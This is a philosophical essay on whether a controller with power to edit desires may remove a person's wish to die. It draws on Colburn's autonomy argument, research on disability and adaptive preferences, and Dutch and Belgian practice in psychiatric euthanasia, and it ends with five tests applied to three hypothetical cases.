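A new desire seems more authentic if the person chose to acquire it. In an example from *Autonomy, Value, and Conditioned Desire*, a man called Hansel is too easily distracted at work, so he undergoes conditioning to make himself want to work. Most people would probably regard his new desire as authentic because he decided to acquire it, even though it came from conditioning rather than argument. Ben would be in a similar position if he asked for stimulation to treat his depression, and he might well say afterwards that he felt like his old self.

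The edited Ana might also tell her friends that she feels as she did at 40, and that the tired woman who wanted to die was never really her. But Ben would be describing a return to how he was before he fell ill, and his friends could confirm much of it from memory, while Ana's friends would remember a healthy woman who had held the same view for decades.

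## Could the wish to die itself be a distorted preference?

Bad circumstances can distort a wish to die, but this is a reason to improve the circumstances, not to edit the person. A controller might disagree. One objection to the edited Ana's contentment was that it came from something done to her and not from her own judgement. The controller could say the same of Carla's wish to die, which came from loneliness and from carers who run her day. If bad options can make a preference lose its authority, then the wish to die may be the one to doubt, and removing it might restore the outlook Carla lost because of her circumstances.

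### Colburn's paradox

Colburn (2013) argues in *Autonomy and End of Life Decisions* that most decisions to die detract from the autonomy of the people who make them. On his view, autonomous people live by what they have decided is valuable and are responsible for how their lives go. Their decisions must shape what happens to them, and it must be fair to hold them to the results. Colburn calls this second condition *evaluative responsibility*. The victim of a highwayman who demands money or death can choose to hand over the money, but can still claim it back afterwards because the threat made every other option unacceptable.

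The argument has four premises:

1. A decision is non-voluntary if the person makes it because they have no acceptable alternative.
2. A non-voluntary decision undermines the person's evaluative responsibility for its consequences.
3. Anything that undermines evaluative responsibility undermines autonomy.
4. At present, most people who decide to die do so because they have no acceptable alternative.

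It follows that most decisions to die are now non-voluntary and undermine autonomy. Colburn calls this a paradox because defenders of a right to choose death usually appeal to autonomy.

Colburn takes his definition of a non-voluntary decision from the philosopher Serena Olsaretti. A decision is non-voluntary if the person makes it because the alternatives fall below an objective standard, for example by threatening a basic need. Merely disliking the alternatives is not enough. To show that most decisions to die fit this definition, Colburn cites studies in which people seeking help to die usually mention pain that nobody can relieve, dependency, or distress for themselves and their families. But these studies mostly concern people who were seriously ill or close to death, so they provide little evidence about people like Ana.

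One could call the conclusion absurd and reject the theory behind it. Colburn replies that anyone who objects to holding people to choices made under threat should accept that responsibility requires voluntariness. Jukka Varelius suggested to him that illness differs from a highwayman's threat because nobody inflicts it on purpose. Colburn answers that better care could relieve much of the pain and dependency, so other people are partly responsible for them. He also thinks that what matters is which options a person has, not how they came about.

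In *Critique of autonomy‐based arguments against legalising assisted dying*, Petersen and Dige (2022) reject the related claim that dying patients in pain cannot make competent decisions. A woman in unbearable labour pain can still choose whether she wants her partner with her, and doctors usually respect a dying patient's refusal of treatment even if the patient is in agony. Colburn can accept this, because the highwayman's victim is competent too. He understands the threat and responds sensibly.

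Colburn does not conclude that anyone should forbid suicide or euthanasia. Preventing people from acting on a considered decision also reduces their autonomy, because they can no longer shape the end of their lives by their own values. His argument does not support editing either. The highwayman's victim is entitled to his money, and nobody would compensate him by making him enjoy being poor. If Carla's wish to die is non-voluntary, she likewise has a claim to better alternatives.

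### What a good choice would need

Colburn wants to change the circumstances in which people decide. He adapts an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, in which someone joins the army because their family would otherwise starve. If the state guarantees everyone a minimum income, the same person might still join, but probably out of patriotism or a wish to see the world. The choice has become voluntary without anyone questioning the recruit's motives.

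For decisions about dying, this would mean good palliative care, so that few people choose death to escape pain, and support that does not leave people feeling powerless. Colburn warns that support can replace one kind of dependency with another. Disabled adults experience dependency very differently under different arrangements, and he recommends that the people who receive support help shape it. He thinks better palliative care strengthens the case for legalising euthanasia, because more of the people who still chose death would be choosing it voluntarily. Opponents of legalisation often present palliative care as a substitute for euthanasia.

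Colburn prefers this approach to investigating each person's motives. An elderly parent might ask to die because she is in pain, because her projects are done, because she wants to spare her children, or because she feels that they want her out of the way. Outsiders may not be able to tell which, and pressing her would be intrusive. He also accepts that better care cannot give everyone an acceptable alternative.

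Conversation can also help show whether a particular person's wish to die is distorted. *Beneficence‐Based Obligations and Ethics Consultation in Assisted Dying* (2025) recommends that professionals offer alternatives to someone who asks for help to die, explain how each could improve their life, and respectfully challenge the request. A person who seriously weighs the alternatives and still wants to die has made a well-considered choice. Editing away the wish would prevent this conversation, because the person would no longer have a request to discuss.

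### Influences that people do not notice

A wish to die can also form without the person understanding why. The patient in *Refusing Life-Saving Treatment, Adaptive Preferences, and Autonomy* could live for several more years with treatment, but he learns that he will eventually be unable to understand what is happening around him. An unconscious process leaves him wanting to die, and he asks his doctor to stop the treatment. Most Western countries allow the doctor to agree if the request is autonomous, but the unconscious process makes it doubtful that this one is.

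His preference may not be adaptive. Perhaps he would always have preferred death to losing his understanding but had never had to think about it. In that case only his options have changed, as with the teenager who chooses philosophy over law once she knows that she cannot be a great composer. He would be more like the fox if he had come to see even his remaining good years as worthless because he could not bear the thought of losing them.

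Colburn sees no reason to think that people who want to die are usually deceived about their reasons. Where they might be, he would make sure that they know and reflect on those reasons, although this can be hard on people who are already distressed. A doctor could therefore tell Varelius's patient what may have influenced him. If the patient still wanted to stop treatment, the influence would no longer be covert. Editing his desires would change his mind a second time, again without his own reflection.

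Circumstances other than health also affect these wishes, as Khader (2013) points out in *Gendered Adaptive Preferences, Autonomy, and End of Life Decisions*. One gendered pressure that feminist philosophers discuss is excessive deference to other people's wishes. A woman who has spent her life looking after her family might find it unbearable that they now look after her, and want to die mainly to stop being a burden. Khader cites a 2008 study of the disproportionate number of women among the patients of Jack Kevorkian, an American doctor who helped people to die, though this disproportion does not show that deference was the cause.

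Petersen and Dige cite data from Oregon and the Netherlands in which vulnerable groups, such as elderly or physically disabled people, did not use assisted dying at disproportionately high rates. They think this is because health professionals protect patients from pressure. But figures for whole groups cannot rule out pressure on a particular woman, and the data do not cover people like Carla, who wants to die but is not terminally ill.

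### Misjudging life with a disability

Some people want to die because they expect life with a disability to be much worse than it would be. Many people expect that paraplegia would make their lives much worse, and some think their lives would then be barely worth living, but many paraplegics report being about as happy as able-bodied people. *It Won't Be as Bad as You Think* (Hanna, 2013) discusses this "disability paradox" and the *affective forecasting errors*, or mistaken predictions about future feelings, that many psychologists think help explain it.

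Several studies have found such a gap. Albrecht and Devlieger interviewed 153 people with disabilities, and *What underlies the difference between self-reported health and disability after stroke?* reports that 54.3% of those with moderate to serious disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent. *Decision-making strategies* compares ratings on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (perfect health). Dialysis patients rated their lives at 0.56, while healthy people who imagined being on dialysis guessed 0.39. People with colostomies rated theirs at 0.92, while people without them guessed 0.80.

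The gap can affect decisions about whether to live. Locked-in syndrome leaves people fully conscious but usually able to move only their eyes. *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury* cites a survey in which 35.8% of healthy people would want doctors to withdraw treatment if they had the syndrome, and another 38.9% were unsure. People who have it rate their quality of life in the same general range as healthy people do. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* cites a survey of 65 people with the syndrome, in which 72% said they were happy and 7% wished for euthanasia. But 58% did not want resuscitation, so being happy does not always mean wanting to live as long as possible.

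Researchers disagree about what such ratings mean. Healthy people may think only about what they would lose, not what would stay the same or how they would adapt. The gap shrinks when researchers ask people to think about ways of adapting. But patients may also use the scale differently, for instance by comparing themselves with other patients. *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?* warns that studies can struggle to separate this from real adaptation, though *Residual Cognitive Capacities* argues that it cannot be the main explanation.

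*A Matter of Taste?*, a study of people with the motor neurone disease ALS, offers a third reading, in which people describe the good things they still have when researchers ask about quality of life, and do not weigh them against the bad. If so, a high rating shows that someone's life has good things in it, but not that these outweigh the bad.

Adaptation is not guaranteed either. *Temporary Setback or Lasting Challenge?* (Kohler and Vanhoutte, 2025) found, in survey data on more than 3,500 Europeans, that three measures of well-being fell substantially when people first had difficulty with everyday activities. Surveys of people who have lived with a condition for years may overstate how common adaptation is, because they miss those who died early or were too ill to answer.

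Some ethicists argue that a person who makes a forecasting error is not deciding autonomously. Others might think that people can ignore any preferences they would form only by adapting. Hanna rejects both views and suggests that people sometimes present concerns about well-being as concerns about autonomy. Someone who has just lost the use of her legs and wants to die may be making her own decision based on a bad prediction. Her doctors could introduce her to people who have lived with paraplegia for years. That would give her a reason to reconsider while leaving the decision to her.

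### Why Carla needs better circumstances

Carla already lives the life she wants to leave, so she is not predicting what it would be like. The disability research does not show that she is wrong, because it compares people with and without impairments, whereas her complaint is that she is lonely and that other people run her day.

The research is more useful as a warning to the people around Carla. *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome* (Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama, 2023) reports that caregivers and relatives also tend to underestimate patients' quality of life. Carla's family may assume that anyone so dependent would want to die, and may accept her wish without asking why she has it.

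Good support might make a large difference. *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome* followed French patients for six years. Their well-being was unrelated to their income, which the researchers think is probably because France has universal health insurance and public funding for help at home. Most lived at home, though those in institutions rated their well-being slightly higher. That difference could be due to chance, but Carla's helpers should still ask what she wants before they rearrange her life.

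Heidarifar (2026), in *Before we judge the preference*, argues that doctors tend either to override a preference formed under constraint or to accept it at face value. She would first ask how the preference came to make sense to the person, whether they have realistic alternatives, and what would have to change to give them some. In Carla's case, the answers suggest that she needs company and control over her own care. If she had both and still wanted to die, there would be much less reason to doubt her wish.

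Editing Carla's desires would leave her without any of these things. Some philosophers deny that badly adapted preferences have authority, but as Symons and Pennings describe their view, it excuses doctors who refuse to act on them. Refusing to help Carla die is a much smaller step than changing what she wants.

The controller might ask Carla to consent to an edit instead, and she might agree because nobody will give her company. Her consent would then also be non-voluntary by Colburn's definition, since she would be agreeing for lack of an acceptable alternative. If the controller could have provided the company, it would be in much the same position as the highwayman. If nobody could provide it, an edit she asked for might still be the kindest option left. Similarly, Colburn does not think that having non-voluntary reasons for dying should take away a person's right to die.

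### Why the argument does not reach Ana

By Colburn's definition, Ana's decision to die is voluntary because she could acceptably choose to go on living pleasantly for centuries. She resembles the parent who was satisfied that her projects were done. Ana's wish passes Colburn's test more easily than that of a patient in agony, whom most people would be quicker to help. This is odd but consistent, because the test measures responsibility for a choice, and a person can be less responsible for a choice and still have a stronger claim to help.

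On Colburn's view, Ana's wish to die does not show that further life is an unacceptable option, because a person's own judgement is not enough to make an option unacceptable. If it were, almost any firm decision could count as non-voluntary, including a decision to leave a dull job.

Ana could still be wrong about her reasons. If everyone around her quietly expected people her age to make room for others, her calm might be deference to them. The controller might also have kept her world so narrow that she had used up what it offered. These possibilities justify asking her questions and offering her new things to do. If she considers them and still thinks her life is complete, the controller has no distortion to correct.

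### Would an endless life with no exit be suspect too?

The option to die can matter even to people who do not want to use it. Colburn (2019), in *The option of assisted dying is good for you*, gives the example of Melanie Reid, a newspaper columnist who has been largely paralysed since 2010. She wrote that she chooses "fiercely" to live, and that knowing she has a choice is a huge comfort. Colburn thinks that without the option she would be trapped and would not be living on voluntarily. Hagens (2020), in *Having a possible escape to end life at your own timing*, connects his own research to this argument and reports that having a possible way to end their life reassures people and changes how they see their suffering.

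Reid has a great deal to endure, whereas someone who enjoyed an endless life would go on living even if she could die. She would go on because she liked it, so having no way to die would not make her choice non-voluntary by Olsaretti's definition. But Colburn also says that people are responsible for a decision to die only if nobody prevents them from choosing otherwise. If the same holds for going on living, then people who are prevented from dying are not fully responsible for staying alive, however happy they are. Their contentment could be real, but neither they nor the controller could check it by seeing whether they would go on living if they were able to die.

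Having the option to die also has a drawback. David Velleman, who worried about family pressure on patients, also thought that people who are given an option may have to justify not taking it. Petersen and Dige reply that dying patients usually have to make decisions about the end of their lives anyway. That reply does not apply to a healthy person with an endless life, who might otherwise never have to think about ending it. Anyone who gave her the option to die would have to make sure that nobody expected her to explain why she was still alive.

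The doubt about having no exit also applies to ordinary mortality. Nobody today can choose to live for a thousand years, so people who say they are content to die at 85 may be devaluing a longer life because they cannot have it. Ana, by contrast, decided that she had had enough when she could still have lived as long as she wanted.

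## When is removing the wish to die a cure?

Removing a wish to die is a cure when an illness caused the wish and the wish goes away because the illness does. Few people would object to curing Ben this way if he asked, but Ana has no illness to cure. Many real cases are harder, because nobody can be sure what caused the wish or because the person refuses the treatment that might show the cause. Doctors in the Netherlands and Belgium have to decide such cases, since both countries allow them to help people die because of psychiatric suffering alone.

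Assisted deaths for psychiatric suffering are rare. According to van Veen, Widdershoven and colleagues (2022), in *Physician Assisted Death for Psychiatric Suffering*, they made up 88 of the 6,938 assisted deaths in the Netherlands in 2020 (1.3%). There were 115 in 2021. *Assisted Suicide and Euthanasia in Mental Disorders* reports 23 in Belgium in 2019.

### Symptom or response?

The Dutch doctors whom Pronk and colleagues interviewed wanted to know whether a wish to die was part of an illness, whether it stayed the same over time and whether treatment might end it. They expected chronic suicidality to come and go for years, often flaring up when the patient felt hurt. One psychiatrist described a patient who, by contrast, no longer ever felt a will to live, and took the constancy of her wish to die as a sign that it was something other than chronic suicidality.

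Constancy is weak evidence, though, because severe depression can be constant too, and Ben may have no good moments either. Another psychiatrist looked for ambivalence, saying that most suicidal people feel it until the end. But ambivalence is an imperfect test, since Vanhie and colleagues found that many patients with persistent wishes to die also felt some wish to live.

How well the wish fits the rest of the person may be a better sign. A general practitioner asked a psychiatrist whether one man's request to die came from depression. The psychiatrist concluded that the man had always done things his own way, that the request was in character and that he had no treatable disorder. Ana's friends could say much the same about her. This comparison is less useful for someone who has been ill since adolescence, because they have no healthy period to judge the wish against.

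An illness can also lead someone to want to die without the wish being a symptom. A person who has coped with a psychiatric disorder for decades may be exhausted by it, as a cancer patient may be by cancer, and decide that they have had enough. The doctors were more willing to consider helping people like this. The illness is a cause of the wish either way, so besides asking whether Ben would want to die if he were well, we have to ask whether the illness has damaged his ability to weigh his situation.

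Treatability is the most troublesome of the signs. One general practitioner said that suicidality that is part of a disease is treatable by definition, and that the distinction between suicidality and a lasting wish to die becomes relevant once doctors have tried everything. On that approach, a failed drug could turn a patient's wish from a symptom into a considered wish, even if the patient's reasons stayed the same.

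Pronk and colleagues doubt that help to die should always be ruled out when the wish to die is a symptom. Some chronically suicidal patients have suffered for years, ask to die and have no treatments left, but their wish is so entangled with their illness that they can no longer reflect on it well. They suggest that a doctor who helped such a patient might plead *force majeure*, the defence that a conflict of duties left no other acceptable choice. They admit that this is controversial. It would relax the requirement of a considered request for some of the patients least able to meet it.

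### No reasonable treatment left

Dutch law requires the doctor to be satisfied that the request is voluntary and well-considered, and that the suffering is unbearable with no prospect of improvement. Doctor and patient must also conclude together that there is no other reasonable solution. An independent doctor has to see the patient, and in psychiatric cases an expert in the patient's disorder must give a second opinion.

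The Belgian conditions, listed in *Improving control over euthanasia of persons with psychiatric illness* (De Hert, Loos and colleagues, 2022), are similar. A competent adult must make a written request, voluntarily and repeatedly, and must have constant, unbearable suffering that nobody can relieve and that results from a serious and incurable illness. The doctor must consult two other doctors, one of them a psychiatrist, and wait at least a month after the request.

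Ana would not qualify in either country, because she is not ill. *Rational Suicide, Euthanasia, and the Very Old* (Wand, Peisah and colleagues, 2016) cites an estimate by Dutch doctors that about 17% of requests for euthanasia came from people who were tired of living. That is not a legal ground without a medical cause. So the person whose wish to die is most clearly considered has no legal claim to help, but this does not give anyone permission to change what she wants.

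Most people who do have a psychiatric illness are also refused help to die. Evenblij, Pasman and colleagues (2019), in *Euthanasia and physician-assisted suicide in patients suffering from psychiatric disorders*, surveyed Dutch psychiatrists, about half of whom replied. They estimated that 1,100 to 1,150 psychiatric patients asked for help to die in one year and that 60 to 70 received it. Psychiatrists described 66 requests that they had refused, about half of them because the patient had not exhausted the alternatives. Of those patients, almost 70% could still have tried medication and 56% psychotherapy. One patient who had treatments left at first tried them and received help to die two and a half years after asking.

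Many of the refused patients resemble Carla as much as Ben, because they also had troubles that no drug treats. Psychiatrists gave "desperate situations in several areas of life" as a main reason in 57% of the refused cases and loneliness in 28%.

Nobody knows how to establish that a psychiatric illness will never improve. *Forensic-psychiatric and medico-legal challenges in euthanasia and assisted suicide* (Tripi, Giantesani and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 articles and found no standard criteria. It notes that an illness that has resisted treatment is less likely to respond to further treatment, but may still do so. Patients often have decades in which they might recover or a new treatment might appear. In a survey of 248 Dutch psychiatrists, 56% thought it was possible to establish that suffering was irremediable.

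Psychiatrists with experience of these cases mostly judge irremediability by the patient's history instead. Van Veen and colleagues report that a panel of 53 Dutch and Belgian psychiatrists agreed that patients should have been ill for several years, tried every indicated biological and psychological treatment and at least one aimed at recovery in a broader sense, and had help with their social situation if they needed it. The panel also agreed that there should be a limit to how many treatments a patient has to undergo. Under this standard, "irremediable" means roughly that the patient has done everything anyone could reasonably ask.

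A controller that could edit desires would make the forward-looking standard impossible to meet. If a wish to die counts as untreatable only when nothing could remove it, no wish would count, because an edit could always remove it. The standard would then depend on whether an edit is a reasonable treatment, which is the question in dispute.

### Must someone try the treatment first?

Of 66 patients in the Netherlands who received help to die for psychiatric suffering, 37 (56%) had refused some treatment, according to *Euthanasia and Assisted Suicide of Patients With Psychiatric Disorders in the Netherlands* (Kim, De Vries and Peteet, 2016), which reviewed published case reports from 2011 to 2014. Among these patients, 18 lacked motivation, 12 feared side effects or harm, and 10 doubted that the treatment would work (some gave more than one reason).

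The 56% includes very different people. One patient had been through extensive treatment and declined only experimental brain stimulation. Another refused all treatment after a suicide attempt and asked to die. The review committee was "puzzled" that the doctor had agreed almost at once, but ruled that the doctor had met the legal criteria. The reports also cannot show whether any of the refused treatments would have worked.

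*Assisted death in eating disorders*, a systematic review of 19 cases, found that in 47% the consulted doctors knew of treatments the patient had not tried but thought they were unlikely to work. It also cites a study in which 28% of patients with personality disorders who received help to die had never had psychotherapy.

Some authors argue that patients should have to try every possible treatment first. Death is irreversible, whereas patients can usually stop a treatment that doesn't help. A depressed person may also refuse treatment because the depression makes it seem pointless, and then the refusal is no more reliable than the wish to die. *Developing the language of futility in psychiatry with care* describes a version of this view proposed by Udo Schuklenk and Suzanne van de Vathorst. A patient with treatment-resistant depression must be competent, and the treatment team or an independent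 clinician must establish that the patient has exhausted the best available options.

Others reply that there is always one more treatment, and that someone could spend the rest of their life trying them. They would let patients reasonably refuse treatment, or count only treatments to which the patient consents. Therapy may not work if patients undergo it only to qualify for help to die, especially psychotherapy, which depends on their cooperation. Dutch law does not require patients to try every conceivable treatment, but those who decline a reasonable one are ineligible for help to die.

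The argument that Ben should try treatment first seems right, if failed attempts have not already worn him out. But it assumes that treatment could succeed and leave the wish intact. If Ben's mood, sleep and concentration recovered and he still wanted to die, his doctors would have learned that depression was probably not the reason. They could learn nothing like this from trying an edit, because an edit removes the wish whatever its source. Asking Ana to try an edit before anyone honoured her wish would therefore be the same as refusing to honour it.

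Requiring treatment as a condition of help is also different from forcing it on someone. According to *Notes on psychiatrist liability around the world regarding suicide*, a separate Dutch act from 2020 authorises involuntary treatment in exceptional circumstances, with danger to oneself or others as a criterion. Ben's doctors might therefore treat him against his will during a crisis and, years later, consider his request to die.

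### When the exit is open

Thienpont, Verhofstadt and colleagues (2015), in *Euthanasia requests, procedures and outcomes for 100 Belgian patients*, reviewed the files of psychiatric patients who asked for euthanasia between 2007 and 2011. Doctors accepted 48 of the 100 requests and carried out 35. Eight of the remaining 13 postponed or cancelled the procedure because having the option gave them enough peace of mind to go on living.

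If that is why these eight went on living, having the option to die did some of what an edit is supposed to do. Nobody changed their desires directly, and they could still have changed their minds. This fits what Melanie Reid wrote about the comfort of having a choice. A controller that wanted Ana to choose to live could try giving her the same option, although this might not work on someone who wants to die because her life is complete rather than because she feels trapped.

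Eight people are very few, and the study had no comparison group. Some of them might have gone on living even if their doctors had refused. They may also have wanted reassurance more than death from the start. One psychiatrist evaluated all 100 patients, and the follow-up ended in 2012. Nobody can find out whether the 35 who died would later have been glad to be alive.

Many Dutch requests for psychiatric euthanasia do not go ahead, but the figures don't show why. Van Veen and colleagues cite a report, not peer-reviewed, on 1,308 patients who asked a specialist euthanasia centre for help on psychiatric grounds. About 20% withdrew their requests and 68% were turned down. Vanhie and colleagues also cite a review of six studies, which concluded that psychiatric euthanasia does not lower the suicide rate in the population as a whole.

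Newer services try to help people with persistent wishes to die without requiring them to give the wish up. At Reakiro, the Belgian centre that Vanhie and colleagues studied, counsellors and peer groups help people explore why they want to die and whether they also want to live, so that they can make a deliberate decision either way. Patients keep their own doctor, psychiatrist and psychologist, and other organisations assess requests for euthanasia, so treatment continues during assessment. De Hert and colleagues want every Belgian patient who asks for euthanasia on psychiatric grounds to have a treatment track like this.

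The 107 Reakiro users surveyed had spent an average of 14 years in mental health care, and they found the centre helpful, particularly the individual counselling. Six reported no current wish to die, although all of them had expressed a persistent one to their counsellor. But the survey cannot show that the centre changed anyone's wishes, because it was conducted only once, had no comparison group, and included many people (59%) who had joined within the previous two months.

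The wish can also ease where assisted dying is illegal. Wand and colleagues describe an 89-year-old Australian widower who wanted euthanasia, which was illegal there, after losing his driving licence and much of his independence. Doctors found cognitive impairment but no depressive illness. Like Carla, he needed a different situation, and after talks with his family he chose a care home near his son and began to look forward to being part of his grandchildren's lives.

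### Capacity and the power to diagnose

Doctors assess a patient's *decision-making capacity*, the ability to understand a particular decision, apply the facts to their own situation, reason about them and express a choice. Ben might have the capacity to manage his money but not to decide about his death, and he might regain that second capacity next month. De Hert and colleagues stress that a choice that seems unwise to the doctor does not prove that the patient lacks capacity. Doctors should look at how the patient reached the choice and which values it expresses.

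This is difficult to apply. In eight of Kim and colleagues' 66 cases, doctors disagreed about whether the patient was competent or had made a well-considered request. In 13, they disagreed about whether any reasonable treatment remained. Critics worry in particular about distorted beliefs, such as a patient's conviction that they are a burden, and some would therefore ban assisted dying for psychiatric suffering altogether. Opponents of a ban reply that physically ill patients can have distorted beliefs too, and that a ban condemns competent psychiatric patients to further suffering.

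Ana would have decision-making capacity both before and after her desires were changed, so we can't use capacity to distinguish a cure from an edit. A controller that relied on capacity alone would have no reason to prefer the original Ana's decision to the edited Ana's.

A controller might therefore claim instead that the person is ill, but such claims have been used to control people. In 1851 the American physician Samuel Cartwright proposed a disease, "drapetomania", that supposedly made enslaved people run away. In the twentieth century the psychiatrist Thomas Szasz argued that psychiatry routinely presents social control as treatment, and he opposed coercive suicide prevention. If wanting to die is enough to show that someone is ill, Ana's insistence that she is healthy can be dismissed as another symptom.

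One safeguard is to look for evidence of illness other than the wish itself. Ben sleeps badly, cannot concentrate and no longer enjoys anything. Kim and colleagues describe a woman in her seventies who found life meaningless after her husband's death. A consultant reported that she did not feel depressed, ate and slept well and followed the news. She received help to die, and the committees counted her as a psychiatric case. On this evidence, though, her wish looks more like Ana's than Ben's.

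Not calling a wish an illness can also harm people. Wand and colleagues warn that doctors may find an old person's wish to die so understandable that they miss a treatable depression or stop looking for alternatives. They suspect something similar happened to an 88-year-old patient, whose doctors may at first have treated her pain less vigorously because of her age. Szasz's approach would protect Ana well but would probably give Ben less help.

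### Five tests

The clinical and philosophical debates suggest five questions to ask before anyone removes a wish to die. None is enough alone. The table applies them to an edit of Ana's desires, an unwanted treatment for Ben's depression, and an edit that would make Carla content with her present life.

| Test | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the wish conflict with the person's other lasting values? | No. It fits what she has believed for decades. | Probably, if he valued his life before he fell ill. | Not clearly. She values company and independence, and the edit would leave her without them. |
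| Did the person agree beforehand? | No. | No, unless he left instructions while he was well. | No. If she agreed only because nobody would keep her company, that would count for little. |
| Does the change still work if the person knows about it? | Yes, if the edit is thorough enough. | Yes. | Perhaps. Finding her company certainly would. |
| Does someone other than the controller judge that it is justified? | An independent doctor would find no illness. | Independent psychiatrists might well agree to treat him. | An independent judge would probably recommend better care. |
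| Does the exit stay open, and can the person have the change undone? | Only if the controller allows it, and she would no longer ask. | Yes, once the crisis has passed. | As for Ana, if the controller edits her. |

Frankfurt would reject the first test, since someone can wholeheartedly identify with a desire that conflicts with everything they used to value. People lose their religion or leave a career at fifty without being ill. Hedonists would also object, because they care about how pleasant Ana's days are, not what she values. The test also assumes that nobody has tampered with her other values. A controller could first give Ana a strong love of long projects and then point out that her wish to die conflicted with it.

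Chwang and Rosemary Carter would not strictly require the second test, since both accept later consent. Chwang makes an exception for brainwashing, so he need not approve of Ana's edit. C. L. Ten would waive the test for people with substantially impaired judgement, which is how most doctors would defend treating Ben. The fourth test then matters more, because somebody has to decide whether the impairment is real.

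The third test comes from Colburn. Donald Bruckner would reject it because he is not convinced that covert influence is a problem. Mele could accept that the test catches deception but would say that it misses the main problem, since an edit bypasses Ana's judgement even if she knows all about it. The test may also be too strict. If Ben recovered because he believed in a placebo, telling him might undo the benefit, yet few people would say that his recovery had wronged him in the way an edit wrongs Ana.

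Existing safeguards have a mixed record on the fourth test. In 1994 the Dutch Supreme Court found the psychiatrist Boudewijn Chabot guilty of helping a 50-year-old woman to die after the deaths of her two sons, but imposed no penalty. She had refused all treatment, and none of the colleagues he consulted had examined her. The ruling led to mandatory independent consultation in psychiatric cases. Even so, seven of the 66 patients in Kim and colleagues' study had no independent psychiatrist involved.

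A Belgian case shows how an assessment by several doctors can depend on one doctor's judgment. A woman in her late thirties asked for euthanasia after a relationship ended, and three doctors took part in the assessment. The doctor who carried out the euthanasia relied on the psychiatrist to judge whether anyone could relieve her suffering. The third, her regular doctor, said he had not known that his note would count as an official opinion. A jury acquitted all three in 2020. De Hert and colleagues, one of whom had helped the woman's family seek access to her records, conclude that the controls failed at every level.

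Official review in both countries takes place after the patient has died. Reviewing an edit afterwards would be no better, because by then Ana would testify in the controller's favour. The judge would have to hear her beforehand and be able to stop the edit. Pettit would welcome that limit on the controller's power. Szasz would object to giving psychiatrists the judge's role. Anyone who thinks that Ana alone has authority over her desires would say that a judge may forbid an edit but can never authorise one in her place. A judge could also share the controller's belief that nobody should want to die.

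If Ben could get an assisted death at the worst moment of a depression, he could lose decades that he would have been glad to have. The fifth test should therefore require that his request can be heard after a period of treatment and reflection. The Belgian wait of at least a month and the long assessments in the Netherlands serve that purpose. Velleman's worry about pressure on people like Carla would remain.

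The option to undo the edit is of little use to Ana if only she can request it, since the edit removes any wish to do so. The controller could make the edit expire after a year so that she could compare the two states and decide. But by then she might dread the return of her wish to die, and restoring it against her will would be a second wrong. She would have to agree to the arrangement, including its end date, before it began, and she has already refused.
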